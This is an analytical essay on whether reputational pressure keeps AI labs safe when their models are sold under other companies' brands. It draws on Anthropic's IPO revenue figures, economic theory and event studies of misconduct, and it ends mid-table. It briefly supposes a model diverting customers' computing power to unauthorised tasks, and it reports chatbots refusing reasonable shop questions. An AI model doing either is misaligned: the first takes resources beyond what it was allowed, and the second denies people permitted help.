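# Does reputational pressure keep AI labs safe when their models are sold through other companies?

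## How frontier models reach users through other companies

AI labs are the companies that train frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Anthropic trains Claude, OpenAI trains the GPT models behind ChatGPT, and Google trains Gemini. All three offer their models through their own apps and also sell them to other businesses, which build them into shopping assistants, legal software and coding tools, often under the businesses' own brands. One reason for a lab to keep its models safe is reputational pressure, the expectation that it will lose business, staff, funding or goodwill if harm it caused becomes known. It is unclear how well this pressure works when the product carries another company's name. No study has measured this directly in AI, so much of the evidence comes from other industries where the public rarely sees the supplier, such as data brokerage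 and contract manufacturing.

Suppose a shopper opens the chat window on a shoe shop's website and asks whether she can return boots she has worn once. The shop rents the chatbot from a company that makes customer-service software. That supplier's program adds the shop's returns policy and some instructions about tone to her question, then sends it all to a model through an API, the interface through which another company's software sends requests to a model and gets answers. The supplier buys its access from a cloud marketplace, a cloud company's service for selling labs' models to businesses. Amazon Bedrock is one, and SemiAnalysis, which publishes research on chips and cloud computing, describes it as a place where customers pick among many language models and get a single bill. Microsoft and Google run rivals. The model's reply travels back the same way, and the shopper reads it under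 the shop's logo.

The shopper is the end user, and the shop, the software supplier and the cloud company are intermediaries. The shopper sees the shop's name and the answer. The shop can usually read the conversations, but it learns which model is running only if its supplier tells it. The supplier knows nearly everything, since it chose the model, wrote the instructions and handles both the shopper's messages and the model's replies. The cloud company knows which account the supplier used, which model it called and how much it was billed.

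The cloud company also learns about the lab's business. In September 2026 Reuters obtained a confidential draft of Anthropic's prospectus, the document a company prepares for investors before it first sells shares to the public. *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋* (龙) relays a warning from that draft that cloud providers can see Anthropic's prices and commercial terms, which may affect how hard they promote its products.

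The lab has less complete information. A second Chinese-language account of the draft, 金融界's *近半AI创收系于亚马逊与谷歌* (2026), explains that Anthropic signs its contract directly with the marketplace customer while the cloud company collects the money. Anthropic would therefore know the software supplier by name, but the contract need not mention the shoe shop or the shopper. Whether Anthropic could read the conversation would depend on where the model runs and what the data terms allow. Labs still know something about what their customers do. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a research firm's profile of the company, reports that Anthropic estimated that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms supplied 5–7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

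If a company's chatbot gets the returns policy wrong, the person who notices does not know which lab made the model, and the lab may never hear about the mistake.

### The sales routes

The shop's chatbot is one arrangement among several. The two right-hand columns below follow from how each route works. They are not survey results.

| Route | How it works | Does the buyer know the model? | Does the end user know? |
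|---|---|---|---|
| Lab's own app | People use the lab's product, such as ChatGPT or Claude | Yes | Yes |
| Direct API | A business connects its software straight to the lab | Yes | Only if the business tells them |
| Cloud marketplace | A business picks the model from a cloud company's menu | Yes | Only if the business tells them |
| Reseller | A software company or consultancy sells access on, with the model's name attached | Usually | Often, if the buyer's own staff use it |
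| White-label product | The product runs on a lab's model and carries only another company's name | Only if the supplier says so | Usually not |
| Fine-tuned version | Another company trains the finished model further to change its behaviour | The company doing the training does; its customers may not | Often not |

The routes overlap. The shoe shop's white-label product comes from a supplier that buys through a cloud marketplace, so a single request belongs in two rows. A cloud customer that selects Claude from a menu knows which model it is buying, but its own users may not know they are using Claude.

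Reselling is the more open kind of indirect sale. Sacra describes a multi-year, $200 million partnership between Anthropic and the data company Snowflake that includes joint selling to large businesses, and reports that the consultancy PwC is including Claude in its work for clients. The accountancy and consulting firm Deloitte has made Claude available to more than 470,000 employees, who presumably know what they are using even though they get it through their employer. Shadow APIs, a less transparent form of reselling, are unofficial services that claim to pass requests on to a lab's official model.

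With white-label products, even the business customer can lose track of whose model it is using. Rework, a software vendor's blog, warns companies that if they run Salesforce's AI features, they are Anthropic customers, whether or not they think of themselves that way. The blog bases this on Salesforce's stake of roughly $5 billion in Anthropic, which does not show which model answers a given request. But a company that buys software with a built-in model can easily come to depend on an AI lab without realizing it.

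A company can also change which model its product uses. Sacra cites a Forbes report from November 2026 that Spellbook, which makes contract-review software, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product. The software could keep the same name through a switch like that, so a lawyer who knew which model it used last spring may not know which one it uses today.

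Fine-tuning puts the most distance between lab and user, particularly when the lab publishes its model's weights, the trained numbers that anyone with enough hardware can download and run. The coding-tool company Cursor built its Composer 2.5 model on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese lab Moonshot. A programmer choosing from a menu might see only the name Composer. Sacra also notes that Fireworks, an American company that runs models for others, offers Moonshot's later Kimi K3 on US-only servers with no data retention. Fireworks can handle those requests without Moonshot seeing them. With a closed model such as Claude, the lab or a cloud company it has a contract with still runs the model, so the lab at least has a customer it can name and cut off.

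### How much of Anthropic's revenue comes through the clouds

Anthropic's stock market listing has produced rough figures for one of these routes. The figures below come from press accounts of the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the public prospectus, and of the earlier confidential draft.

| Period | Total revenue | Share through cloud marketplaces | Marketplace sales |
|---|---|---|---|
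| 2023 | $41 million | 11% | about $4.5 million |
| 2024 | $386 million | 32% | about $124 million |
| 2025 | $4.585 billion | 47% | about $2.16 billion |
| First half of 2026 | $16.286 billion | 48% | about $7.8 billion |

The revenue totals come from Rijo (2026), *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, which took them from the public filing. The shares for 2023 to 2025 come from the draft, as 龙 reports them. The 48% comes from EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026), which also gives 11% for 2023, so the draft and the public filing agree on the one year for which both figures are available. The dollar amounts in the last column are the revenue totals multiplied by the shares, except for 2025, where the draft gave the amount. The 2025 share covers Amazon and Google, but by 2026 Anthropic was also selling through Microsoft's cloud.

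The share of Anthropic's revenue that comes through the clouds rose steeply for two years and then almost levelled off, but cloud sales kept growing. Anthropic sold more than three times as much through the clouds in six months of 2026 as in all of 2025. Its total revenue then reached $17 billion in the third quarter alone, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. If the share held at 48%, about $8 billion of that came through cloud marketplaces.

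These percentages depend on a disputed accounting method. Anthropic counts the full price of a marketplace sale as its own revenue and records the cloud company's cut, about 16% of the price, as a marketing cost. OpenAI has told investors and staff that this inflates Anthropic's reported revenue by billions of dollars. Anthropic replies that it is the principal in the sale under established accounting rules because it sets the price and delivers the service. The dispute matters little here, since subtracting the cloud companies' cut, about $351 million in 2025, from both marketplace sales and total revenue lowers the marketplace share that year from 47% to about 43%.

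The harder problem is that the percentage measures who took the order, not how many end users are unaware of the model, and it could overstate or understate that number. A bank that buys Claude through Bedrock for its own analysts counts towards the 48%, even if every analyst knows the model's name. The figure also leaves out any software company that connects straight to Anthropic's API and sells a white-label chatbot, though none of its users may know the model. Subscription revenue is slightly more informative, because subscribers know they are using Claude. Sacra puts subscriptions at 21% of revenue for the first nine months of 2026 and usage charges at the other 79%. So something under 79% of Anthropic's revenue could come from products whose end users do not know the model. That is a very loose upper limit, since usage charges also cover programmers working in Claude Code, Anthropic's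 own coding tool, and staff at firms with enterprise accounts.

Anthropic's split may not apply to other labs. Anthropic has concentrated on business customers, and five of them supply about a quarter of its revenue. OpenAI and Google have far larger consumer audiences. By Sacra's figures, ChatGPT had more than 1 billion weekly users in August 2026, and the Gemini app passed 1 billion monthly users the same month. Those two labs probably do a larger share of their business under their own names, though user counts don't measure revenue and many of those users pay nothing. Google also complicates the comparison because it owns one of the clouds, so a business that buys Gemini there is buying from the lab that made it, while a business that buys Claude there is buying through one of Anthropic's competitors.

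### Mapping the chain from public documents

Revenue shares reveal little about which organisations are connected further down the supply chain. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) trace these connections in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*. They started with 36 companies that provide large models and ran Google searches on each, month by month, from November 2022 onwards. They then used a language model to identify, from the pages found, which organisations supply, invest in, own or work with others. The resulting map draws on more than 13,000 documents and links about 9,700 organisations. They used public pages rather than paid financial databases so that anyone can look up the text behind a given link.

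This dataset is very useful for understanding the top of the chain but much less useful for cases like the shoe shop, as Cen and colleagues acknowledge. Public documents omit private deals, and because the search began with model providers, coverage is densest around them. More than half of the organisations appear in fewer than three rows of the data. A $200 million partnership gets a press release, but there usually isn't one when a shop rents a chatbot from a software supplier that in turn rents a model from a cloud company. The links nearest the end user are therefore the most likely to be missing, and the lack of a recorded link between a lab and a product is weak evidence that none exists.

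### Whose harm, and whose reputation

Reputational pressure works only when the audience can take something away from the company. For example, after OpenAI began testing adverts in some tiers of ChatGPT, Anthropic ran a Super Bowl campaign promising to keep Claude free of them. Because Anthropic spent money to be known for that promise, it would lose subscribers and face ridicule if it broke it.

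Investors are another audience for a lab's reputation, and a newly important one. In *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed two days before trading began, Anthropic offered about 801 million new shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each, or $56 billion to $63 billion in total, so a scandal that week would have been expensive. The shares have traded on the Nasdaq since November 19, and *Anthropic makes stock market debut* (Revell, 2026) reports that index funds could soon hold them as well. These funds buy by formula, so they are unlikely to sell because Anthropic's reputation is damaged. Some intermediaries also have a financial stake in the lab. Amazon sells Claude through Bedrock and owns part of Anthropic, and Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon booked $16.8 billion in pre-tax gains on that holding in the first quarter of 2026. A cloud company with such a stake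 would share in the losses if Anthropic's reputation suffered.

Reputational pressure also depends on who is harmed. Counterparty harm falls on those who deal with the company, such as its customers or investors. If a lab's coding agent deletes a paying customer's database, the customer knows whom to blame and can switch to a competitor. Third-party harm falls on people who have no dealings with the company. If a fraudster uses a model to write convincing messages and a pensioner who has never used a chatbot loses her savings, she has no business to withdraw from the lab and may never learn that AI was involved.

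Selling through intermediaries blurs this distinction. The shopper with the boots is the shop's customer, so a wrong answer that costs her money is counterparty harm for the shop. But she has no contract with the lab and may never have heard of it. Although she was using the lab's model, her relationship to the lab is much closer to the pensioner's than to that of the business with the deleted database. She would have been the lab's customer if she had asked the same question in its own app.

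## Three views of what reputation does when the lab is out of sight

The shopper with the boots cannot take her business away from a lab she has never heard of, so the lab may have less reason to protect her than to protect users of its own app. Scholars of accountability in AI supply chains give reason to expect that pressure on a lab fades as its name disappears from the product. A more optimistic view is that business buyers, such as the shoe shop's software supplier, discipline labs better than the public does, because they are informed, buy repeatedly and can switch to another lab. Others think reputational pressure is too weak even in a lab's own app, and that the law must keep labs safe however their models are sold.

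All three views draw on the same economics of why a company would bother to sell a good product at all.

### Repeat business as a bond

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked how buyers could get good quality if no court enforced a seller's promises. If buyers cannot judge quality before paying, a seller can charge for high quality, deliver low quality and keep the difference. But if every buyer finds out and leaves, the seller loses its profit on all future sales. That future profit works like a bond, a sum the seller forfeits by cheating.

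An honest seller earns a profit of H each period, while a cheat earns C in one period and then loses every customer. If the interest rate per period is r, honesty is more profitable when C/H is less than (1 + r)/r. At an interest rate of 5%, cheating is more profitable only if it brings in more than 21 times an honest period's profit. A period here is the time between purchases. For a business that buys from a lab every week, the weekly interest rate is about 0.1% and the threshold is roughly 1,000. That exaggerates the deterrent, since a business needs more than a week to notice a problem and switch, but frequent purchases do make cheating less attractive.

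The bond also requires a profit. If competition pushes the price down until it barely covers costs, the seller has nothing to lose and will cheat even if buyers share everything they know. Klein and Leffler conclude that buyers who want good quality have to pay a premium for it.

They also assume that buyers know which firm they are dealing with. If buyers don't know, one firm's bad product costs the whole industry sales and the firm bears only part of the loss, so quality falls. The assumption fails for the shoe shop's customer but holds for the software supplier, and much of the disagreement is about which case matters more.

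Intermediaries create a further problem in this theory because a retailer with no stake in a manufacturer's brand can spoil the product. Klein and Leffler's example is Coors, whose unpasteurised beer had to stay cold. Coors appears to have given wholesalers exclusive territories and kept retail prices up so that sellers earned enough to justify refrigeration. A lab has a similar reason to police a reseller that advertises the lab's name, but less reason to police a white-label product, because a bad experience with it damages another company's brand.

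*A Theory of Collective Reputations* (Tirole, 1996) models groups whose members' records are only partly visible, so outsiders judge each member partly by how the group has behaved. In the case of AI, a shopper who gets a wrong answer may decide that chatbots in general are unreliable, and careful labs then lose trust because of a careless one. In Tirole's model, newcomers to a distrusted group gain so little from behaving well that they don't try, so a single bout of misconduct can leave the group worse off permanently.

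Tirole's 1993 working paper, an earlier version of the article, gives an example that is more encouraging for AI. Car buyers don't know which worker, foreman and engineer built their car, but the manufacturer does and can fire them for poor work. Tirole calls this delegated exclusion. If the software supplier is like the manufacturer and the lab is like the worker, the shopper's ignorance may not matter much, provided the supplier can tell when the model is at fault and can replace it.

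*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written while all three worked at OpenAI, applied this kind of reasoning to AI companies. Buyers who know that a product is dangerous, or learn it from accidents, will avoid it or pay less. The company also risks damage to its reputation, lawsuits and tougher regulation. If it expects to deal with the same customers and regulators for years, it should spend money on safety even if it cares only about profit. Askell and colleagues regard pure profit-seeking as a worst case, since the people who run and staff AI companies usually care about avoiding harm too.

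### The case that pressure fades with the lab's name

*Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) introduces the "accountability horizon", the point in a supply chain beyond which a company cannot see. Companies generally know whom they deal with directly, and perhaps whom those companies deal with, but little beyond that. A lab that can see only as far as the software supplier cannot easily anticipate harm in the shoe shop, and the shopper cannot blame the lab if she doesn't know which one made the model.

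Even someone who can see the conversation may struggle to work out what went wrong. *Position is Power* (2025) applies the accountability horizon to system prompts, the hidden instructions that steer a model's replies. Each company in the chain can add instructions but can read only its own. If the chatbot gives a harmful answer, the shop, the supplier and the lab may each have part of the explanation.

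Cobbe and colleagues argue that AI service providers arrange their supply chains to keep control while avoiding responsibility, through contracts that let them change or withdraw a service at will and that disclaim accountability for what happens when customers use it. In *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025) describe how the companies then blame each other. The intermediary says the lab changed the model, the lab says the intermediary built it into the product badly, and the injured person goes from one support desk to another. The company whose name is on the product takes the reputational damage, even when the fault began with the lab.

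Employees may not make up for much of this, even though a lab that loses its engineers' respect can lose the engineers. Widder and Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers for *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* (2022) and found that they often did not see the questions in responsible-AI guidelines as theirs to answer. An article on this research for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute compares OpenAI with Nike. OpenAI disavowed responsibility for the pay and conditions of workers who filtered traumatic content for ChatGPT because a subcontractor employed them, much as Nike at first did over sweatshops.

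Other work raises similar concerns. *No One to Blame* (2026) lists supply chains that cross organisations among the conditions that prevent accountability, and Cen and colleagues give fragmented responsibility as one reason for mapping the AI industry.

Most of these scholars are writing about accountability, which is stricter than reputation. Cobbe and colleagues mean that a company has to explain itself to a body that can impose consequences, which requires finding the right company. News coverage can hurt a lab without that step, because readers may turn against a famous lab even if nobody has worked out how much it was at fault. Research on accountability gives good reasons to expect weaker reputational pressure when a lab's model is sold under another company's brand, but it does not measure how much weaker.

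### The case for business buyers

No comparable group of scholars has argued that business buyers put reputational pressure on labs. The case for this view is mostly Klein and Leffler's argument, applied to the part of the chain where buyers know the seller. The software supplier knows whose model it is renting and pays for it continually. It can also test two competing models on a thousand typical customer questions before choosing one, which shoppers won't do.

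The intermediary also has its own name to protect. Intermediaries take the blame for labs' mistakes, as Hopkins and colleagues observe, so they have a strong reason to avoid labs that make many. The public's anger could then reach the lab indirectly, through a cancelled contract. Hopkins and colleagues themselves accept that large enterprise customers can have notable influence over the companies that supply their models.

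Cobbe and colleagues are more doubtful, because a provider with many customers depends only a little on each, while a customer may be unable to run its business without the provider. This objection is strong when the customer is a small software company. It is weaker for the five customers that together supply about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue, because the lab would lose around 5% of its revenue, on average, if one of them left.

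Hopkins and colleagues point out, though, that a company changing models may have to rebuild parts of its product, test everything again and retrain staff, which can deter even a well-funded company. Some companies switch anyway. Spellbook did so with its contract-review software, though for commercial reasons rather than safety.

It is less clear that buyers would leave over the harms that matter most to everyone else. A bank wants a model that doesn't leak its records or make up figures. It has little financial reason to pay extra for one that is slightly less likely to help a stranger build a weapon, since nearly all of that harm would fall on other people. The two concerns sometimes overlap. If a model diverts a customer's computing power to tasks nobody authorised, the customer gets a larger bill, and the same behaviour is a warning sign for anyone worried about losing control of AI.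 A lab that fixes the problem to keep the customer also makes other people safer. Where the concerns don't overlap, better-informed buyers may not put any more pressure on the lab.

### The case that only law is strong enough

Askell and colleagues give several reasons to think a lab would spend too little on safety even if every AI product prominently carried its name. Users cannot judge a complex model for themselves, any more than they can evaluate aviation software, and waiting to see which models cause accidents is a poor way to learn about irreversible harm. Many of the victims will not be customers. When a court buys a biased tool for assessing defendants before trial, for example, the defendants suffer. And a company cannot lose more than it is worth, so it may give too little weight to a disaster that would cost more than that.

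Competition adds to the problem. If the first lab to build a system gets most of the reward, each lab can gain by cutting safety work to move faster. Its competitors then do the same, and they all end up in roughly the same competitive positions as before, but with riskier models. Askell and colleagues ask why this doesn't routinely happen in the pharmaceutical industry, where speed is also valuable. They think the most likely explanation is that regulation, liability and market pressure together make established industries pay for more of the harm they cause.

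Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, are concerned that labs reveal so little about their testing and internal governance that outsiders find it hard to check their safety claims. A lab could therefore have a good reputation it has not earned. Kierans and colleagues want clearer liability and much fuller documentation of safety decisions. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, start from the same problem as Cobbe and colleagues, that nobody sees the whole supply chain. They conclude that regulation should extend along the chain and allocate responsibility according to what each company contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented.

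Klein and Leffler thought contracts with enforceable penalties could be cheaper than reputation where an outsider can easily measure quality. They suggested that government standards might work better where contracts are costly to write and cheating is very profitable. Their extreme example is money, which costs almost nothing to produce and offers huge gains to a dishonest issuer, so governments usually supply it.

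Law has some of the same weaknesses as reputation. A court has to decide which company caused the harm before it awards damages, so a victim who cannot trace the model to the lab that made it may not win any. Rules that apply before release avoid this problem, but they require regulators to understand systems that the labs themselves find hard to predict. Even if reputation is too weak, a particular law may not do better.

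### The penalty as a multiplication

The three views are easier to compare if reputational pressure is written as an expected penalty:

**Expected penalty = chance that someone notices the harm × chance of attribution × chance that those who learn of it withdraw business × business at stake**

Attribution means linking a harm to the lab whose model contributed to it. Each probability is conditional on the earlier steps having happened. All the numbers below are invented.

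| Invented case | Noticed | Attributed | Business withdrawn | Business at stake | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to a user of the lab's consumer app | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 | $1 billion | $180 million |
| Third-party harm through a white-label product | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | $1 billion | $6 million |
| Harm to a large business buyer | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.8 | $500 million | $216 million |

These numbers illustrate the optimistic view. The business buyer produces the largest penalty, even though only half as much business is at stake, because it is likely to notice the problem, knows whose model it bought and is willing to leave.

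The $6 million figure is weaker evidence that pressure fades than it seems, because this case differs from the consumer app in two ways: the lab's name is missing, and the victim is not a customer. If the lab's own app had harmed the same stranger, the chance of attribution would rise to 0.9 and nothing else would change. The penalty would then be $18 million, which is 90% less than the penalty for harming a user. Hiding the lab's name cuts that $18 million by two-thirds, to $6 million. Other numbers would give a different split, but attributing the whole gap to the missing name overlooks the effect of who was hurt.

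The shopper with the boots doesn't fit neatly into any of the rows. Her case is closer to the business buyer's if the supplier notices her complaint, traces it to the model and threatens to leave the lab. If the supplier ignores the complaint, the lab has almost nothing to fear.

People who favour law would compare each penalty with the harm. If the incident in the consumer app did $1 billion of damage, a $180 million penalty would make the lab bear 18% of it. The lab would still have too little reason to prevent the incident, even though the app carries its name.

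The formula is a simplification. The chances in it can rise together. A disaster that killed many people would attract investigators, who might well identify the model, and the lab could then lose far more than one channel's sales. Lost sales also overstate the lab's loss, because it no longer pays to serve those customers. Including resignations or a falling share price would require putting a dollar value on them.

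### Protections in the model and protections around it

Weak reputational pressure in one sales channel does not necessarily mean weak protection there, because labs train some safeguards into the model itself. These model-level safeguards, such as a tendency to refuse requests for help with making weapons, are present in every product that uses the model. Channel-level safeguards, such as monitoring and age checks, are added around the model in one product or sales route.

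Suppose a safeguard would reduce the yearly chance of each incident in the table by ten percentage points. The lab would save an expected $18 million a year in its consumer app, $21.6 million with the business buyer and $0.6 million in the white-label product. If the safeguard is a monitoring system that costs $5 million per channel, a lab that cares only about money will install it for the app and the business buyer but not for the white-label product. But if the lab can get the same protection by spending $5 million on training the model, it will do so because the total saving is $40.2 million, and the white-label product will be protected too.

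A lab therefore has reason to base model-level safeguards on the combined pressure from all its channels, and channel-level safeguards on the pressure in that channel alone. Klein and Leffler made a similar point about companies that sell many products. If customers who get one bad product stop buying the company's whole range, the company risks its profits on the whole range whenever it sells a bad product. With AI, the products are linked even if customers don't make that connection, because the same model runs in all of them.

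This is the best reason to think that people using a hidden model are safer than one would infer from the $6 million figure. It applies only to harms that also occur where the lab is visible. If a debt collector's white-label product pesters people in a way that never comes up in the lab's own app, the app's users will not complain about it, and the lab has little reason to train the behaviour away. An intermediary that fine-tunes the model may also weaken the lab's protections.

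The drawbacks of model-level safeguards also add up across channels. Hopkins and colleagues describe a shop whose chatbot refuses reasonable questions about cleaning products or BB guns because the model's maker considers those subjects unacceptable. The shop loses customers over a precaution it never wanted. If enough businesses complain, a lab might make the model itself more permissive and put the strict filters only in its own app, which would leave the white-label product without that protection.

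Intermediaries can add safeguards, but labs may respond by doing less. Fast Company's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* describes a mathematical model that the article's author built with Jon Kleinberg and Hoda Heidari. In it, a company that makes a general-purpose AI model and a company that adapts it each decide how much to spend on safety and performance. A weak safety requirement that applies only to the adapting company can make the final product less safe, because the AI model's maker may cut its own effort by more than the other company adds. Well-chosen requirements on both companies can improve safety and, in some settings, leave both better off financially. The mathematical model does not establish how often real labs behave this way.

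### Where the views part

One disagreement is about whether companies lose business only when they harm their own customers or also when they harm strangers. If only harm to customers matters, hiding the lab's name makes less difference to third-party harm than the accountability scholars' work might suggest, because the lab would have lost little business anyway. Studies of how share prices react to corporate misconduct can help settle this, although they come from other industries.

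Reputational pressure also depends on whether anyone can trace a harm to the lab. Even when a product doesn't name the lab, the pressure could persist if journalists, researchers or the intermediary can identify the model afterwards. If they usually can't, the public can't punish the right lab, and victims who sue will have trouble too.

The three views also lead to different expectations about safeguards. If reputational pressure weakens when the lab's name is out of sight, channel-level safeguards should be weaker in products sold by other companies than in the lab's own app. If business buyers are the stricter judges, the products they buy should be at least as well protected as the app. Equal safeguards would still be consistent with the view that stronger laws are needed, since protections can be the same everywhere and still be inadequate.

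Finally, the optimistic view depends on what business buyers demand. They may well refuse to renew a contract after a data leak or a week of bad answers. But unless they also ask how a model could harm people outside the contract, their bargaining power will do little to protect people like the pensioner who lost her savings to a fraudster.

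## Which kinds of harm cost a company its reputation

Economists have tested for decades whether companies lose business when they harm people they don't do business with, though not for AI labs. They mostly look at share prices around the day wrongdoing becomes public. If investors expect customers to leave or lenders to charge more, the company should lose more market value than it pays in fines.

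### Separating reputation from fines

The standard method is the event study, which compares a share's return around an announcement with the return it would probably have had otherwise. Researchers use earlier prices to estimate how closely the share follows the market, then calculate:

**Abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)**

β measures how strongly the share moves with the market, and α is its average daily return when the market stands still. Suppose a bank is worth £10 billion and has a β of 1 and an α of zero. On the day a regulator announces that the bank mis-sold mortgages, the market rises by 0.5% and the bank's shares fall by 2%. The abnormal return is −2.5%, a loss of £250 million. Researchers then subtract what the bank has to pay:

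**Reputational loss = abnormal fall in market value − fines − compensation**

If a bank's market value falls by £250 million on the day its misconduct is announced, and the fine is £10 million and compensation is £40 million, the reputational loss is the remaining £200 million. This is investors' forecast of what worse terms with customers, lenders and others will cost the bank, and it can be wrong. It also includes the effect of anything else they learn that day, such as that the bank must give up a profitable line of business. If the news leaked a month earlier, the estimate will miss much of the fall.

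Armour, Mayer and Polo (2015), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, reduced these problems by using British cases from 2001 to January 2011. The financial regulator and the London Stock Exchange then normally announced nothing until they had finished a case and set the penalty, so investors learned of the misconduct and the penalty on the same day. Investors also had little reason to expect private lawsuits afterwards. Of the 341 announcements, 83 concerned listed companies or their subsidiaries. From these, Armour and colleagues removed cases that had leaked, cases with no stated compensation figure and cases that coincided with other company news or a change of ownership. For the remaining 40, they measured abnormal returns from the day before the announcement to the day after.

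| Cases (figures are shares of market value) | Abnormal price change | Fine | Compensation | Estimated reputational loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 40 | −1.68% | 0.15% | 0.12% | 1.41% |
| Harm to customers or investors (26) | −2.62% | 0.13% | 0.18% | 2.31% |
| Harm to third parties (14) | +0.24% | 0.19% | 0% | None (a gain of 0.43%, not statistically significant) |

Armour and colleagues found that, across all 40 cases, reputational losses were nearly nine times the fines, excluding compensation. Compared with fines and compensation together, the losses were about five times as large overall, and about seven times as large when customers or investors were the victims.

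Companies that harmed third parties paid slightly larger fines, relative to their size, than those that harmed customers or investors, so lighter fines don't explain why they escaped reputational damage. Losing the profits from misconduct doesn't seem to explain the difference either. Among companies that harmed customers or investors, those whose misconduct had clearly been profitable lost no more than the others.

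Still, 14 cases is a small sample. A rough 95% range, calculated from the published figures, runs from a reputational loss of 1.8% to a gain of 2.7%, so a moderate loss is possible. Half of the third-party cases were failures to report share trades properly to the regulator, which is very different from defrauding a pensioner. When Armour and colleagues adjusted for company size, timing, industry and the size of the penalty, the gap between the two groups shrank from 2.8 percentage points to 1.5 but remained statistically significant.

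### Fraud against investors

The losses are much larger when a company deceives its own shareholders. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) studied all 585 companies that US authorities pursued for misreporting their finances between 1978 and 2002. On average, these companies lost 38% of their market value as the news came out.

Some of that fall was a correction, because the false accounts had inflated the share price. For a company worth $1 billion, the average loss of $380 million would consist of about $93 million in correction, $33 million in expected legal penalties and $253 million in lost reputation. The reputational loss was over 7.5 times all the legal penalties. It tended to be larger for companies that relied more on implicit contracts, meaning promises that customers and suppliers cannot easily enforce in court. That fits Klein and Leffler's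 theory, in which companies keep such promises to avoid losing future business.

These figures may overstate the power of reputation. *Financial Crime and Punishment* (de Batz and Kočenda, 2023) combined 480 estimates from 111 event studies of financial crime and found signs that studies with large price falls were more likely to be published. Correcting for this reduced the average fall from 4.8% to 2.1%. The correction applies to the whole fall, before subtracting fines, so it cannot be applied directly to the ratios above, but it is a good reason to suspect that they are too high.

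Karpoff and colleagues also studied only companies that were caught, whereas a company deciding whether to cheat has to consider the chance of being caught. They give a very rough indication of that chance by reporting about 40% as many enforcement actions as companies that restated their accounts. de Batz and Kočenda cite a much lower estimate, that US authorities detect and punish only 3.5% of financial misreporting. If getting caught costs a company 25% of its value in lost reputation, the expected loss is 10% of its value if the chance of being caught is 40%, and less than 1% if the chance is 3.5%.

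### Why polluters keep their customers

Pollution is a better test of third-party harm than late trade reports, because it can seriously harm people who have never dealt with the company. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that companies that broke environmental laws lost market value, and that those with larger legal penalties lost more. But the losses were about the same size as the legal penalties, so almost none of the lost value could be attributed to reputation.

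Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, reproduced this result and then repeated the test with newer cases. They again found no significant reputational penalty, and the total falls in value were smaller than before. Average fines had risen, but not as fast as the companies' market values. Publication bias is also a less likely explanation for the difference between victims, since journals published the finding of no reputational loss twice.

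The usual explanation is that customers' own dealings with the company haven't changed. A builder who buys steel from a polluting mill gets the same steel as before, while a saver whose bank mis-sold her a bond has reason to doubt the next thing it offers her. A 2012 survey by Karpoff fits this pattern. According to de Batz and Kočenda's summary, it found that markets reacted most strongly to accounting fraud and weakly or not detectably to environmental violations.

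Some customers might leave a polluter on principle. Iacobucci (2014), in *On the Interaction between Legal and Reputational Sanctions*, separates this deliberate punishment from reputational loss, in which people avoid a company because they expect a worse deal. A builder who boycotts a polluting steel mill may pay more for steel, while everyone living downstream benefits whether or not they joined the boycott, so in a large market most buyers will leave the punishment to others. Buyers who avoid a bad deal benefit directly, so they don't have the same reason to leave it to others.

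A company could still lose business for harming strangers if the harm showed how it treats everyone. Iacobucci notes that wrongdoing may show that a company cares little about harming others, which would worry anyone who trades with it. A hospital might reason that a lab that is careless about helping hackers is probably careless with patient records too. This is plausible, but investors don't seem to have expected many customers of banks and polluters to think this way.

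### Data breaches and public scandals

A broader study, *Hacking Corporate Reputations* (Akey, Lewellen and colleagues, 2024), examined 287 corporate data breaches and about 2,700 other damaging events, including pollution, discrimination and faulty products. From ten days before the news to thirty days after, the companies' shares fell by an average of 1.5% for the breaches and 1.02% for the other events.

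Consumers reacted as well as investors. Their regard for a company's brands fell by about 5.6% in the two years after a breach, and local news coverage became more negative. After the other events, companies lost slightly more of their customers than usual. Hostility on Twitter faded in about five days, but companies' market values stayed low relative to the book value of their assets for up to four years.

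This weakens the distinction between victims less than it first seems to. Nearly all the breaches exposed the records of customers or employees, who deal with the company directly. For the other events, Akey and colleagues averaged harm to customers together with harm to strangers, so the extra customer losses could have come from faulty products rather than pollution. They also did not subtract legal penalties from the price falls, so a 1% fall after a chemical spill might be no more than the expected fine, as in the earlier research on pollution.

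They also selected events that influential news organisations had reported. *Signalling ESG Misconduct* (Muktadir-Al-Mukit, 2026) used the same data supplier but included far more incidents, 44,859 at 2,309 listed US companies. Share prices fell by only 0.08% to 0.12% on average. They fell further when an influential outlet carried the story or when the incident was severe. Environmental incidents had a detectable effect only if severe.

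Very severe harm to strangers can be expensive for a company. Muktadir-Al-Mukit cites the 1984 gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, which killed more than 3,000 people immediately and cut the company's share price by 31.5%. Investors presumably expected enormous damages claims as well as lost business, so the figure doesn't show how much of the fall came from damage to the company's reputation.

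On balance, the distinction holds up fairly well for ordinary misconduct. It is less certain for disasters, which are rare and bring legal costs that are hard to separate from reputational losses.

### Sorting AI harms by victim

The same distinction can apply to harms involving AI. In this table, the victim's dealings are with the lab, even if another company's name is on the product.

| Harm | Who suffers | Do they deal with the lab? |
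|---|---|---|
| A lab leaks a client's confidential files | The client and anyone named in the files | The client does; the others may not |
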